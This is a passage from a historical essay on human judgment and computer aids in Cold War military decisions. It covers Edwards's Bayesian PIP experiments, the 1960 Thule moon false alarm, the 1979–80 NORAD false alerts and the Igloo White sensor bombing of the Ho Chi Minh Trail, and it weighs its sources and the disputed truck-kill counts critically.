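None of this shows that PIP was more accurate, because the wars were imaginary and no formula linked them to the reports. Edwards acknowledged this, but argued that when several methods favor the same conclusion, the best one reaches it from the least information. His argument is reasonable if people really are conservative, but a method that gave every report too much weight would pass the same test.

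The better evidence on accuracy comes from a smaller experiment by Phillips, in which the correct answer could be calculated. Multiplying people's likelihood ratios gave results roughly comparable with the correct ones, sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough. People who estimated the running odds did far worse. So the scheme probably corrected a real error, at least in the laboratory.

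Researchers at Ohio State's Laboratory of Aviation Psychology were testing related systems. Many of their situations repeated often enough that they could count how frequently each kind of evidence went with each hypothesis, and the computer could use those counts instead of human estimates. Edwards thought this suited medicine better than war, where few situations repeat. In three other Ohio State studies, which Schum, Goldstein and Southard reported in 1966, people did supply the estimates. Bayes's rule, applied to these estimates, gave the correct hypothesis higher odds than the same people gave it directly. Edwards gives no figures for these studies, but they led him to expect that PIP's lead would shrink when the evidence unfolded as a connected story. The reports in his own experiment were deliberately unrelated to each other, which he called its least realistic feature.

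The Michigan scenarios also contained almost no strong evidence. In early trials, the team included a radar report of a probable missile heading for New York. Students couldn't accept that the next intelligence item didn't mention the city's destruction, so the team removed such reports. The experiment therefore shows how people combine many weak hints, but it provides very little information about the moment when a warning system reports an attack.

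### Who decides in Edwards's scheme

Edwards then tested whether the people estimating likelihood ratios should see the probabilities the system had accumulated so far. Eleven of the original students took part. Six saw the probabilities and five did not. Reports that changed the odds tenfold for those who couldn't see the probabilities changed them only about 4.4 times for those who could. Edwards concluded that people who saw the probabilities were adjusting their estimates to get the result they wanted, so designers should hide them. He expected this rule to be hard to enforce.

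With so few people the result is only suggestive, and again nobody knew the right answer. But it is awkward for human control, because it suggests that the operator contributes most reliably when he doesn't know what his contribution is doing. He has expert knowledge and some time to use it, but he only supplies inputs and can't see the conclusion, and he has no authority to change it.

Edwards gave overall supervision to an experienced officer, the commander. The commander could reject the system's opinion if it was absurd given what he knew about the enemy. Edwards called this "a sort of veto power" and hoped the commander would seldom, if ever, use it.

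This veto is a problem if Edwards was right about conservatism, because the commander is conservative too, and a correct conclusion will often look too extreme to him. Suppose the computer gives odds of 99 to 1 while he estimates 2 to 1 from the reports. The computer may have combined the evidence better than he did, or it may have counted one report several times. He can't tell which from the final number. He needs the reports and ratios behind it, and enough time to go through them. Edwards suggested showing some of the underlying information alongside the system's conclusion, as an aid to intuition.

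Edwards listed 13 steps in making a decision and assigned each to people, machines or both, much as Fitts's group had done. He gave the final choice among actions to machines rather than to the commander. The machines would pick the action with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, suppose alerting the bombers means a loss of 10 if no attack comes, failing to alert them means a loss of 100 if one does, and the other outcomes involve no loss. At a 38 percent chance of attack, the expected loss is about 6 from an alert and 38 from waiting, so the computer orders the alert. It would have done so after the second report, because with these losses an alert is the better choice at any probability above about 9 percent.

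The important human decisions in this version come before the crisis, when people list the possible wars and the available actions and decide how bad each outcome would be. This gives them real authority, which they can arguably exercise more calmly than an officer could with bombers approaching. But the officer on duty has that authority only if he helped set those values or can change them during his watch. Edwards acknowledged that the computer can't suggest that the enemy is doing something nobody put on the list.

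### Would naval commanders follow the advice?

*The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea* (1961), a student thesis at the Naval War College, explains why a commander at sea might welcome help. Ships still passed the tactical picture by voice radio, telephone and grease pencil, much as the manual air defense centers did. The commander depended completely on this information, which was likely to be out of date, wrong or hard to understand. The Navy was about to try out the Naval Tactical Data System, whose shipboard computers would exchange information with other ships at intervals of less than ten seconds. The thesis argues that computers should also make some decisions automatically.

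R. M. Hanes and J. W. Gebhard, of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, studied whether commanders would accept such ideas. Gebhard had written the Fitts report with nine others. Hanes and Gebhard wrote a Confidential report in 1962 on the acceptance of standard operating procedures in tactical decisions, and a Secret one in 1963 on commanders' acceptance and use of automated procedures. Another Confidential report from 1963 dealt with commanders' problems in working with computers to defend ships against aircraft. Public reference lists give the titles of these reports but not their results, so they don't show how often the officers followed the computer.

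Even an acceptance rate would show little about how well a commander catches a computer's mistakes. Suppose a computer makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and a commander accepts 90. If he rejects exactly the ten wrong ones, he has caught every mistake. If he rejects ten at random, he will on average reject nine right ones and accept nine wrong ones, and the ship would do better to follow every recommendation. A useful experiment has to include some wrong recommendations and count how many the commander catches. Later researchers have also studied people's reliance on AI advice this way.

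To catch a wrong recommendation, the commander needs some idea of how the computer arrived at it. In a paper in *Information System Science and Technology* (Walker, 1967), Lewis Clapp of the Computer Research Corporation described a typical manager who reads computer reports every morning and makes major decisions from them. The computer's workings are "a black mystery" to him, so he can't use the results selectively or allow for the system's faults. Clapp blamed poor communication between designers and users, and compared the situation to sending a blindfolded man down the Los Angeles Freeway at 80 miles an hour. He offered no data, but the manager he described cannot judge the computer's output, however much authority he has.

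### The Army's staff officers

The Army worked on more modest problems. Its Seventh Army in Germany was developing the Tactical Operations System, a computer system that stored reports about enemy and friendly units for commanders and their staffs. *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* (Ringel, Baker and colleagues, 1969) summarizes experiments that the Army's Behavioral Science Research Laboratory conducted on the system.

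In one experiment, people watched an enemy force build up over nine slides and had to say what kind of unit it was. Preliminary findings showed that they did better with a simple computer aid that kept a running total of the equipment sighted. They also did better with a work method that needed no computer but made them consider all the relevant information. The computer aid left the interpretation to the person, so he kept more control than in Edwards's scheme, though he presumably also kept his conservatism.

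Ringel and colleagues expected computer aids to help most when reports conflicted or were unreliable. They thought people might evaluate highly reliable information as quickly and accurately as a machine. In a supporting experiment, people recognized complex patterns of activity that appeared in 80 percent of the displays but missed patterns that appeared less often. This result fits poorly with the Fitts list, which includes perceiving patterns among human strengths, and with Licklider's hope that people would handle the improbable cases.

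The laboratory also found signs that people who lacked confidence put off acting, even when they had enough information to decide correctly. A conservative commander could lose time in the same way. Unlike in the RAND crew experiments, telling people how they had done made little difference to their accuracy or confidence. The researchers suggested this was because the subjects had no systematic procedure for the feedback to help them correct.

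NATO rules required intelligence officers to give every report two six-point ratings, one for accuracy and one for reliability. The laboratory designed flow charts to help, but the charts made the ratings neither faster nor more accurate, and the researchers concluded that officers didn't have time for the system. They proposed asking the officer for one number, the probability that the report was true. Edwards wanted people to make a similar kind of judgment, but the researchers proposed it because officers lacked time, without any theory of Bayesian computing.

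The most troubling result came from the routine task of entering messages into the computer. An officer had to choose the right format for each message before entering it. When 14 people did this with 47 messages, they chose the wrong format 22 percent of the time, and a special aid didn't improve their accuracy. The computer usually rejected a message in the wrong format, which delayed it, but sometimes accepted it and stored it where nobody would find it. The commander kept full authority over his decisions, but he could make them without seeing a report that his staff had already received and entered.

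## The Thule false alarm of 1960 and human judgment in missile warning

Edwards's team had dropped a radar report of a missile heading for New York because their students couldn't make sense of it. On October 5, 1960, NORAD officers had to interpret a similar report. A new missile-warning radar in Greenland had picked up the moon, and the display at their headquarters in Colorado went to its highest alarm level. They decided the alarm was false. Officers reached the same conclusion about several alarms in 1979 and 1980, and the Secretary of Defense assured the president that "human safeguards" would keep such errors from getting out of control. These cases give his claim some support, but none of the alarms came when anyone expected an attack.

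### From a radar echo to an alarm level

The Air Force proposed a set of missile-warning radars in June 1955, then shelved the plan because it would have cost about $1.3 billion. Sputnik revived the plan within weeks in late 1957, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official history for the Air Defense Command. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) was to have radars at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. Thule began operating first, at the end of September 1960.

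Each of Thule's four detection antennas was 165 feet high and 400 feet wide and covered 40 degrees of the horizon. Its beams swept from side to side in two flat "fans", one tilted 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. A missile rising from the Soviet Union would pass through the lower fan and then the upper one. A missile 1,000 nautical miles away and climbing at one nautical mile a second would take about a minute to pass between them. The radar measured the missile's position, course and speed, and a computer used these to estimate where it would land, to within 300 miles.

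The results went by undersea cable and land lines to NORAD's operations center in Colorado Springs. The display there showed the estimated launch and impact areas, the minutes left until the next impact, a summary of the threat and an alarm level. The engineers had to choose how much evidence should set off an alarm. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a once-secret study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes their choice as a compromise between reporting every conceivable attack and keeping false alarms rare. The system was meant, roughly, to warn reliably of an attack that exceeded a small threshold, set somewhere between 2 and 15 missiles.

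The plans also included tracking radars, which could lock onto a suspicious object and follow it, partly to reduce false alarms. Thule was supposed to have three, but the Department of Defense had capped spending, and in October 1960 the site had none. The first was not finished until the following July. The officers in Colorado therefore lacked the instrument meant to help them check an alarm.

NORAD had little time to check a warning by other means. Air defense planners expected a missile to take between 33 and 46 minutes to reach the United States, and BMEWS to give between 15 and 37 minutes' warning. In that time NORAD had to interpret the data and alert the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Secretary of Defense and the president. The president's orders then had to travel back through the Secretary and the Chiefs to the forces. If we assume five minutes for the assessment and three for relaying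 the orders, the shortest warning would have left the president seven minutes to decide. An Air Force plan of January 1961 allowed 15 minutes just to get him into the air and away from Washington.

### What happened on October 5

Thule had been in limited operation for less than a week when the moon rose in front of its antennas. Staff of its manufacturer, the Radio Corporation of America, were running the station, which would not be ready for fully automatic operation until the end of January. A radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return. The radar sends out more pulses in that time, so the equipment could presumably mistake the moon's echo for one from something much closer.

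In Colorado the alarm reached level five, the highest at the time. Ray writes that the system reported something in the lower radar fan and, 20 minutes later, in the upper one. Wainstein and colleagues mention echoes in only one fan. Ray's version fits a rising object better, although 20 minutes seems short. At Thule's latitude the moon climbs no faster than about 3.5 degrees an hour, so it should have taken about an hour to move from the center of one fan to the center of the next. Perhaps the radar picked it up near the fans' edges.

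Both histories report that the computer predicted no impact points. This was good evidence against an attack, because a computer that had calculated the paths of real missiles should have been able to predict where they would land. But it wasn't conclusive, because the equipment was so new that the missing predictions might have been another fault.

Wainstein and colleagues add that the duty officers found the warning incredible given the state of the world, "including the incongruous fact that Chairman Khrushchev was in New York." He was attending the United Nations and was unlikely to order a missile attack on the country he was visiting. In terms of Bayes's rule, the officers' prior odds of an attack were very low, and one doubtful radar report was not enough to overcome them. Khrushchev's visit was especially useful evidence because it didn't depend on the radar, but the officers had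 it only by luck, since he was usually in the Soviet Union.

A third piece of evidence was that no missiles had landed, though neither account credits the officers with using it. By the time the upper fan detected the moon, 20 minutes had passed, and missiles detected with only the minimum warning would already have hit. A commander can't plan to rely on this evidence, because in a real attack it would come too late.

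Engineers soon found a way to keep echoes from the moon out of the computer, but other false alarms followed. Passing vehicles and test equipment at Thule caused electrical interference, which the system reported as missiles in a single fan. Satellites and their fragments were harder to tell from missiles because they crossed both fans, and they set off alarms at Thule and Clear until engineers fixed the problem in July 1961. The Air Force had asked in 1957 for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, but Wright (2015) notes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that its designers had not thought of the moon. Until engineers learned what to filter out, the operators at the display had to recognize the remaining false alarms themselves.

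### The story as people usually tell it

Wright also repeats the best-known detail, that the radar reported an attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent," but gives no source. The closest figure in Ray is 99 percent, the expected chance that BMEWS, with both detection and tracking radars, would detect a missile raid. That is different from the chance that an alarm is real. A radar that detects 99 out of 100 raids can still raise false alarms every week, and if nobody ever attacks, all its alarms will be false. The 99.9 percent claim may have come from a misreading of the detection figure, but that is a guess.

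According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, the radar reported dozens of missiles and NORAD went to its "maximum alert level". Both Ray and Wainstein and colleagues confirm that the alarm was at the highest level, but that level was a reading on a display and doesn't show that any forces went on maximum alert. Neither Ray nor Wainstein and colleagues give a number of missiles.

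In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asks his intelligence chief, Brigadier General Harris Hull, where Khrushchev is, and calls off the alert when Hull says he is in New York. The official study supports the claims that Khrushchev was there and that officers took this into account. But it refers only to "duty officers", and Ray doesn't mention Khrushchev or any conversation. Slemon may well have asked the question, but neither official account confirms it.

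The most dramatic account of the alarm is also the least reliable. *Alice in Wonderland*, on the website of the Danish peace group Det danske Fredsakademi, quotes a popular book from 1973 in which aircraft took off, crews fueled missiles and officers had their fingers on buttons. The book calls the radar White Alice, but Ray's history uses that name for a communications network in Alaska. Ray describes no such preparations, and Wainstein and colleagues say the alarm had no serious consequences. Official historians had little reason to dwell on any panic, so the officers may have been less calm than these accounts suggest. Still, there is no good evidence that forces prepared to attack.

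### Who could order a launch

The alarm went to people because nobody had given the warning system authority to launch anything. Only the president, or a lawful successor, could approve the use of nuclear weapons in a general war, with the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs taking part in the decision. In 1960 the president would have relied mostly on bombers. Nobody could recall a missile, as Wainstein and colleagues note, but under an arrangement called positive control, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) could send its bombers into the air on a doubtful warning to save them from destruction, then bring them back if the warning turned out to be false.

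Some SAC commanders, including General Power, doubted that the United States would ever launch missiles without "definite proof" of an attack, which might mean waiting for the first explosions. BMEWS couldn't supply such proof. It sometimes broke down, and missiles from submarines could bypass it. The Air Force was also installing a Bomb Alarm System, whose sensors near likely targets would report nuclear explosions. It would have been a useful independent check, but it too broke down and gave false alarms.

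One serious argument for relying less on the president's judgment was that a few Soviet missiles might kill him and his successors before anyone could give an order. The Joint Chiefs therefore proposed what they called an explicit retaliatory doctrine. Political and military leaders would agree on a response in advance, and if the chain of command went silent, commanders with their own warning and explosion displays would carry it out once the attack reached a specified point. On October 20, 1960, fifteen days after the moon alarm, the Chiefs also recommended a shorter line of succession for such emergencies, which could pass the decision to a senior officer. Wainstein and colleagues do not connect the recommendation with the alarm, but they object that the Chiefs made no provision for political control over the decision to start a nuclear war.

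The Soviet Union later built something close to what the Joint Chiefs had proposed. Its Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, could launch a semi-automatic strike if nuclear weapons were exploding and the leadership had stopped communicating. A few officers in a bunker would make the final decision to launch.

The Kennedy administration wanted to give the president a better chance of surviving and more time to think. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, told the White House that the chain of command was "highly vulnerable in almost every link." The Army, Navy and Air Force had separate communications networks, and nobody staffed the emergency command posts around the clock. The war plan included no way to stop an attack once the president had ordered it. Over the next decade the Department of Defense tried to join its command posts and communications into a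 single network, the Worldwide Military Command and Control System. It also introduced coded locks on weapons and a rule that no one could handle a nuclear weapon alone.

Missiles in hardened silos and submarines did even more to separate warning from retaliation, because they could survive an attack. A president who had them could wait to see whether an alarm was real, without the pressure to use forces that might be destroyed in 15 minutes.

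The president would still have known very little. Wainstein and colleagues report that in exercises during the 1960s, leaders had to decide knowing only roughly where and when some number of warheads would land, and perhaps which country had sent them. Yet the war plan's handbook called for the president to decide whether to spare Moscow's government centers, or whether to strike China as well as the Soviet Union.

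The pressure to act quickly also continued. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that obtains secret government documents, notes that war planners wanted to be able to strike some targets as soon as they had warning. According to the Archive, BMEWS gave them a rudimentary ability to do this, and in the early 1970s satellites that detected the heat of missile launches made it more practical, raising the warning time to perhaps 27 minutes. By then, the main barrier to a US missile launch on warning alone was policy rather than technology.

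### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's display showed a mass missile attack. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. According to Brown, software for simulating an attack had somehow got into the live warning system, which passed the simulated attack on to other command centers as designed. Most of the later details come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

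| | October 5, 1960 | November 9, 1979 | June 3, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The radar took the moon for missiles | A simulated attack entered the live system | A faulty circuit put false numbers into messages |
| What the display showed | The highest alarm level, but no impact points | A mass attack, including over 200 submarine missiles | 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| Main evidence against an attack | No impact points; Khrushchev in New York | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Satellites and radars detected nothing |
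| Action by US forces | None in the official accounts of the alarm | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off | Bomber crews started their engines; an airborne command post took off in the Pacific |

In 1979, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the attack shown on the display didn't match the satellite and radar data. The Pentagon's duty officers held a Threat Assessment Conference, an emergency telephone conference one level below the one that would have included the president. They concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real.

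Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that nuclear forces had not gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown's account is probably more accurate here. He had a reason to make the episode look harmless, but he was writing secretly to the president within two weeks of it. Later writers may have confused this episode with the one in June 1980, when SAC crews did go to their bombers.

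Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning with news of about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the president would have between three and seven minutes to decide. He was about to call Carter when the assistant called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story years later and may have mixed up details from different alarms. If he had the outline right, people at the warning centers could compare the display with the sensors, while Brzezinski, who would advise the president, had only the number his assistant gave him over the telephone.

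The alarm of June 3, 1980, had a different cause. NORAD's computer constantly sent messages to SAC and the Pentagon giving the number of incoming missiles, which was normally "000". A 46-cent circuit apparently failed and turned some of the zeros into twos. The same thing happened on June 6. In the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), another memorandum to Carter, Brown admitted that the officers at NORAD had no way to see the messages they were sending and assumed that the other centers saw the same data they did. The error didn't appear on the screens of NORAD's officers, who were the people best qualified to recognize it.

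Brown thought that fixing the circuit, improving the software's poor error-checking or adding the missing monitor beforehand would have prevented the alerts or ended them sooner. NORAD switched to a backup computer while engineers worked on all three weaknesses. They added alarms that sounded at NORAD whenever the computer sent out a missile warning, so that officers could check it and telephone the other centers. The change was sensible because it gave a person both the information and the means to correct a mistake.

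### Testing the claim about human safeguards

Brown warned Carter that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but told him in June 1980 that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" because people would check the data. Independent computer experts were more cautious, concluding that the June events "by themselves" could not have led to an improper use of nuclear weapons.

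The evidence partly supports Brown. In 1979 and 1980, people had enough time to compare the computer's output with sensors that the fault hadn't affected. They did so, and nobody asked the president for a decision. These checks were real safeguards. An automatic system that launched missiles when the displayed number was high enough would have launched them by mistake on June 3, 1980.

But checking the sensors works only if the sensors are right. In November 1979 and in 1980 the errors were in NORAD's computers, whereas in 1960 the radar itself was wrong. A similar error occurred on October 3, 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook an object in space for a submarine missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. In such cases the officers needed another sensor watching the same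 area. They might also have had little time, because the assessment in November 1979 took almost six minutes and the coastal radars built in the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' warning of a submarine missile.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that officials too readily blamed false alarms on a chip or a tape, when the alarms were symptoms of deeper problems in the command system. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of money. Thule had lacked its tracking radars in 1960 for the same reason. In both cases, officers on duty had to make up for a safeguard that others had decided not to fund. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he found the complacency about them disturbing.

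Sagan also argued that the same alarms could have been much more dangerous in a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. This seems right, because the duty officers of 1960 relied on the political situation to reject the warning. The same reasoning would lead officers to take a false alarm more seriously when war seemed likely. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, added that the safeguards had weakened by the late 1970s, when plans came to include launching missiles while an attack was under way. Before that, officers had expected to wait for confirmation of the attack.

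Another danger, which American safeguards couldn't control, was that Soviet officers might have detected the American bombers starting their engines and taken that as a sign of attack. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter after the 1979 alarm that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger." The State Department's reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable." When reporters asked in 1980 whether an American false alert could set off a chain reaction, a defense official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

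The six serious alarms, counting the moon, Mount Hebo, November 1979 and three in May and June 1980, all ended harmlessly, but they are too few to show that the risk was small. If each had carried a one in ten chance of ending in a nuclear launch, all six would still have ended harmlessly about 53 percent of the time. The record is also biased, because if one of them had led to a nuclear war, there might be no archive and few historians left to record it. The details of how officers dismissed each alarm are better evidence than the count, and they suggest that these particular alarms were still several decisions away from a launch.

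The record also contains no real attacks. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right every time, so the alarms can't show how well these officers would have recognized a real attack. They rejected the 1960 warning partly because a Soviet attack seemed incredible at that moment, but a well-planned surprise attack would also have seemed incredible.

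## Igloo White: operators and sensor data in the bombing of the Ho Chi Minh Trail

From December 1967, in a program later named Igloo White, the Air Force dropped electronic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of routes that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies through Laos to South Vietnam. Unlike the missile alarms, which never led to the use of a weapon, these sensors led to bombing night after night because a computer had registered movement on a road. People interpreted the signals, picked the targets and released the bombs, but most of them never saw a truck and often couldn't tell whether they had hit one. The Air Force claimed 20,000 trucks in one dry season. If the discount that intelligence agencies applied to pilots' claims was right, the real number was about 5,000.

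Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) recounts that Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and part-time Pentagon consultant, suggested in January 1966 that the United States build a barrier across Vietnam and Laos. McNamara asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists, whether it was feasible. In August they told him that bombing North Vietnam had had no measurable direct effect on its ability to support the war in the South. They proposed a barrier of mines and sensors, and McNamara ordered one the next month. The section across South Vietnam was never finished, but the section in Laos survived. The mines there failed because damp ruined their explosive. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, describes a colonel who drove a staff car over some of them without setting any off. The sensors remained useful for finding trucks. Laos was officially neutral, and the National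 Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* notes that the United States couldn't send large numbers of ground troops there, so usually nobody on the ground could confirm a target.

### Reading the trail from a printout

Most of the sensors were either seismic, which detected ground vibration, or acoustic, which contained a microphone. Fighters usually dropped them beside a road in strings of three to six. According to *Igloo White* (Caine, 1970), a secret Air Force history from the middle of the program, a camera photographed the ground from horizon to horizon at the moment of release. Staff used the picture to calculate where each sensor had landed, to within about 40 to 60 meters.

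The sensors' radios were too weak to reach Thailand, so aircraft circled over the region and relayed the signals to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom. About 400 people worked there for a unit called Task Force Alpha, with two large IBM computers. In the early months the relay system lost 40 to 60 percent of the data, but by early 1969 the loss had fallen to about 17 percent. According to Caine, at most 837 sensors could work at one time with the equipment of 1969, and slightly more than 2,000 with its planned successor, so the network of some 20,000 sensors that Air & Space Forces Magazine describes can't all have been working at once.

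Every five minutes the computer printed a sheet showing each sensor's activity in each of the previous 40 minutes, on a scale that went up to six. An analyst, whom the Air Force called a Ground Surveillance Monitor, looked for patterns in the numbers. If four sensors half a mile apart responded at 9:00, 9:02, 9:04 and 9:06, something was probably moving along the road at 15 miles an hour. If all four responded in the same minute, thunder was a better explanation.

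Wind, rain, earth tremors and animals, especially frogs, also set off the seismic sensors. The North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail to create false signals. In early 1968, during the siege of the Marine base at Khe Sanh, where the Air Force had moved many of the sensors, American bombs and shells set them off so often that the analysts couldn't log every activation.

A lack of signals could also mislead the staff. Several times in 1968 the number of signals fell sharply, as if traffic had stopped. The staff eventually found that American EB-66 aircraft, jamming enemy electronics to support B-52 strikes, had interfered with the relay. Some routes also had no sensors at all. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks appeared in South Vietnam after traveling the length of the trail undetected.

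### From one activation to a strike

The closest link between sensors and bombing was Commando Bolt, an operation that began in November 1969. A three-man team known as Sparky FAC ran its strikes from a balcony in the control room at Nakhon Phanom, Thailand. FAC stands for forward air controller, normally a pilot who flies near the target and directs other aircraft to it by eye. The Sparky controller was an experienced fighter pilot, but he directed aircraft from the balcony, beside an intelligence officer who interpreted the sensor data.

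People had to make a judgment at every stage:

| Who | What they had to judge | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Planning committee | Which stretches of road to cover with sensors | Terrain, jungle cover, the information they wanted |
| Audio monitor and spectrum analyst | Whether a sound came from a truck, an aircraft or people talking | The sensor's microphone |
| Sparky controller and sensor interpreter | Whether a set of activations was a real target | The screen, other sensors, the audio report |
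| Sparky controller and sensor interpreter | Where and when to strike | The computer's estimate of the target's speed |
| Airborne command post | Whether to send aircraft | Sparky's request and the aircraft available |
| Aircrew | Whether to release the bombs | A position and a time; on some aircraft, radar |
| Aircrew and photo interpreters | What the strike had hit | Fires, explosions, later photographs |

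The accounts disagree about who could listen to the microphones directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that only the crews of the relay aircraft could, while Caine describes specialists at Nakhon Phanom who did so as well. Caine is probably right, since he was writing while the center was in operation. Either way, a person identified the sound, not the computer. A listener who decided that it was a truck typed this into the computer, which then printed a T on the sheet in place of the activity number.

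Once the Sparky team accepted a target, they called up a map of the road. A line of light, which they called the worm, moved along the road at the target's computed speed, and the screen showed when the target would reach each of several strike points chosen in advance. The team might decide that a truck would reach point Echo at 36 minutes past the hour and ask for bombs there at that time. They could then send the aircraft corrections if the truck changed speed.

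Without these corrections, a small error in the truck's estimated speed could make the bombs miss. Suppose the truck is three miles from the strike point and seems to be moving at 15 miles an hour, so it should arrive in 12 minutes. If it actually averages 13 miles an hour, it will still be about 2,100 feet short when the bombs fall. The cluster bombs covered an area about 3,000 feet long, so they would reach only 1,500 feet toward the truck. In this example, the team could tolerate a speed error of only about 10 percent, and a stop to let another truck pass would cause a larger error than that.

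The bombs covered about 1,100 feet on each side of the target, so one load could fall across roughly 150 acres of jungle to hit a few trucks. Brigadier General William Evans, the Air Force general who oversaw its use of sensors, told reporters in 1971 that the service attacked an area because "we never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets."

Two kinds of strike team answered Sparky's calls. The Panther teams flew slow propeller aircraft and attacked only when they could see. The Flasher teams flew jets at night and in cloud. Some of the jets found the strike point with LORAN, a radio navigation system. Navy and Marine A-6s also had a radar that could detect moving vehicles.

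Detections often did not lead to a strike. In March 1968 Seymour Deitchman, a visiting Pentagon scientist, heard that aircraft attacked after only about 15 percent of them. Seventh Air Force headquarters in Saigon controlled the aircraft, and Deitchman feared that the center had become merely a sophisticated way of finding targets for the old kind of air strike. Task Force Alpha directed strike aircraft from October 1968 until April 1969, when Seventh Air Force took this authority back. Even in Commando Bolt, aircraft were sometimes unavailable when trucks passed and sometimes circled with nothing to attack.

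### Counting truck kills

The Air Force measured the campaign largely by the number of trucks it destroyed or damaged, usually combined into one figure. Aircrews and airborne controllers reported what they saw, such as a fire or an explosion. Reconnaissance aircraft photographed some of the strike sites afterward, and photo interpreters looked for wrecks. Seventh Air Force both directed the strikes and published the totals.

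This evidence was weakest for the strikes that depended most on sensors. By January 14, 1970, nobody had observed the results of 64 percent of the Flasher strikes. On the night of January 11, the crews reported that 23 attacks had caused four fires and silenced one antiaircraft gun. Later photographs seemed to show 19 destroyed trucks, but nothing confirmed that the Flasher teams had hit them. The crews may have done much more damage than they knew, or other aircraft may have destroyed those trucks. Unless interpreters have an earlier photograph of the same place, they also may not know when a truck was destroyed.

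Seventh Air Force's totals rose quickly. The last two columns below apply the two discounts that skeptics used at the time.

| Dry season | Trucks claimed | After a 30 percent discount | After a 75 percent discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

The 30 percent figure comes from the staff of a Senate subcommittee, who wrote in April 1971 that most American officials, even Air Force officers, discounted the claims by about that much. The staff also wrote that the latest annual total greatly exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted the pilots' claims by 75 percent. The CIA said that its own sources contradicted the Air Force's numbers, but Air & Space Forces Magazine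 calls the 75 percent formula arbitrary. Neither discount was based on a count of wrecks, so the discounts reflect how little the skeptics trusted the claims and don't establish how many trucks the Air Force hit.

Caine's own figures raise a similar doubt. He estimates that about 1,300 trucks were in Laos, with about 275 on the road at any given time during the night. He also reports that observers counted 27 trucks destroyed or damaged a day in December 1968 and 44 a day in April 1969. At the April rate, the Air Force would have hit as many trucks in 30 days as there were in Laos. If all the trucks hit had been on the road, a truck that drove every night would have had an even chance of being hit within four nights.

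This is possible if the North Vietnamese repaired damaged trucks quickly and kept bringing in new ones. But crews may also have mistaken other fires for trucks, or counted the same truck twice, and the estimate of 1,300 may have been too low. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported from its allies roughly matched the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He thought the match made the claims a reasonable starting point for discussion but didn't prove them. Imports would also have replaced trucks that wore out on bad roads, so the comparison is a fairly weak check. The claims were probably too high, but the evidence doesn't justify correcting them by 30 percent, 75 percent or any other figure.

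Most of the claimed truck kills didn't depend on Igloo White. According to Caine, sensors helped locate about 15 percent of the trucks struck in the 1968–69 campaign and contributed to about 25 percent of those destroyed or damaged. The most effective weapon against trucks was the AC-130 gunship, which carried low-light television and an infrared camera, and its crews found most of their targets without Igloo White.

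There is better evidence that the sensors counted trucks accurately than that the strikes destroyed them. In November 1969 a Seventh Air Force study compared the analysts' counts with the number of trucks that airborne controllers saw. The two were very close, though the analysts slightly overcounted large convoys. This is good evidence that the analysts could interpret the sensor printouts correctly. But the comparison could include only convoys that a controller had seen, so it is weaker evidence of the analysts' accuracy on nights when cloud hid the road and the sensors were the only source. It also didn't measure how many trucks survived an attack.

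Caine nevertheless considered the whole system effective. He cited a rise in trucks hit per sortie from 0.4 in November 1968 to 0.6 a year later, and a fall in the supplies getting through from an estimated 29 tons a day to 12. The hit rate depends on the disputed kill counts, and the Air Force used sensor data in its supply estimates. Caine also mentioned efforts to assess bomb damage with sensors, which would have meant checking the system's results with the same instruments used to choose its targets. Nalty's official history, by contrast, concluded that the bombing campaigns did no more than inconvenience the enemy.

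### Young's argument about manual work

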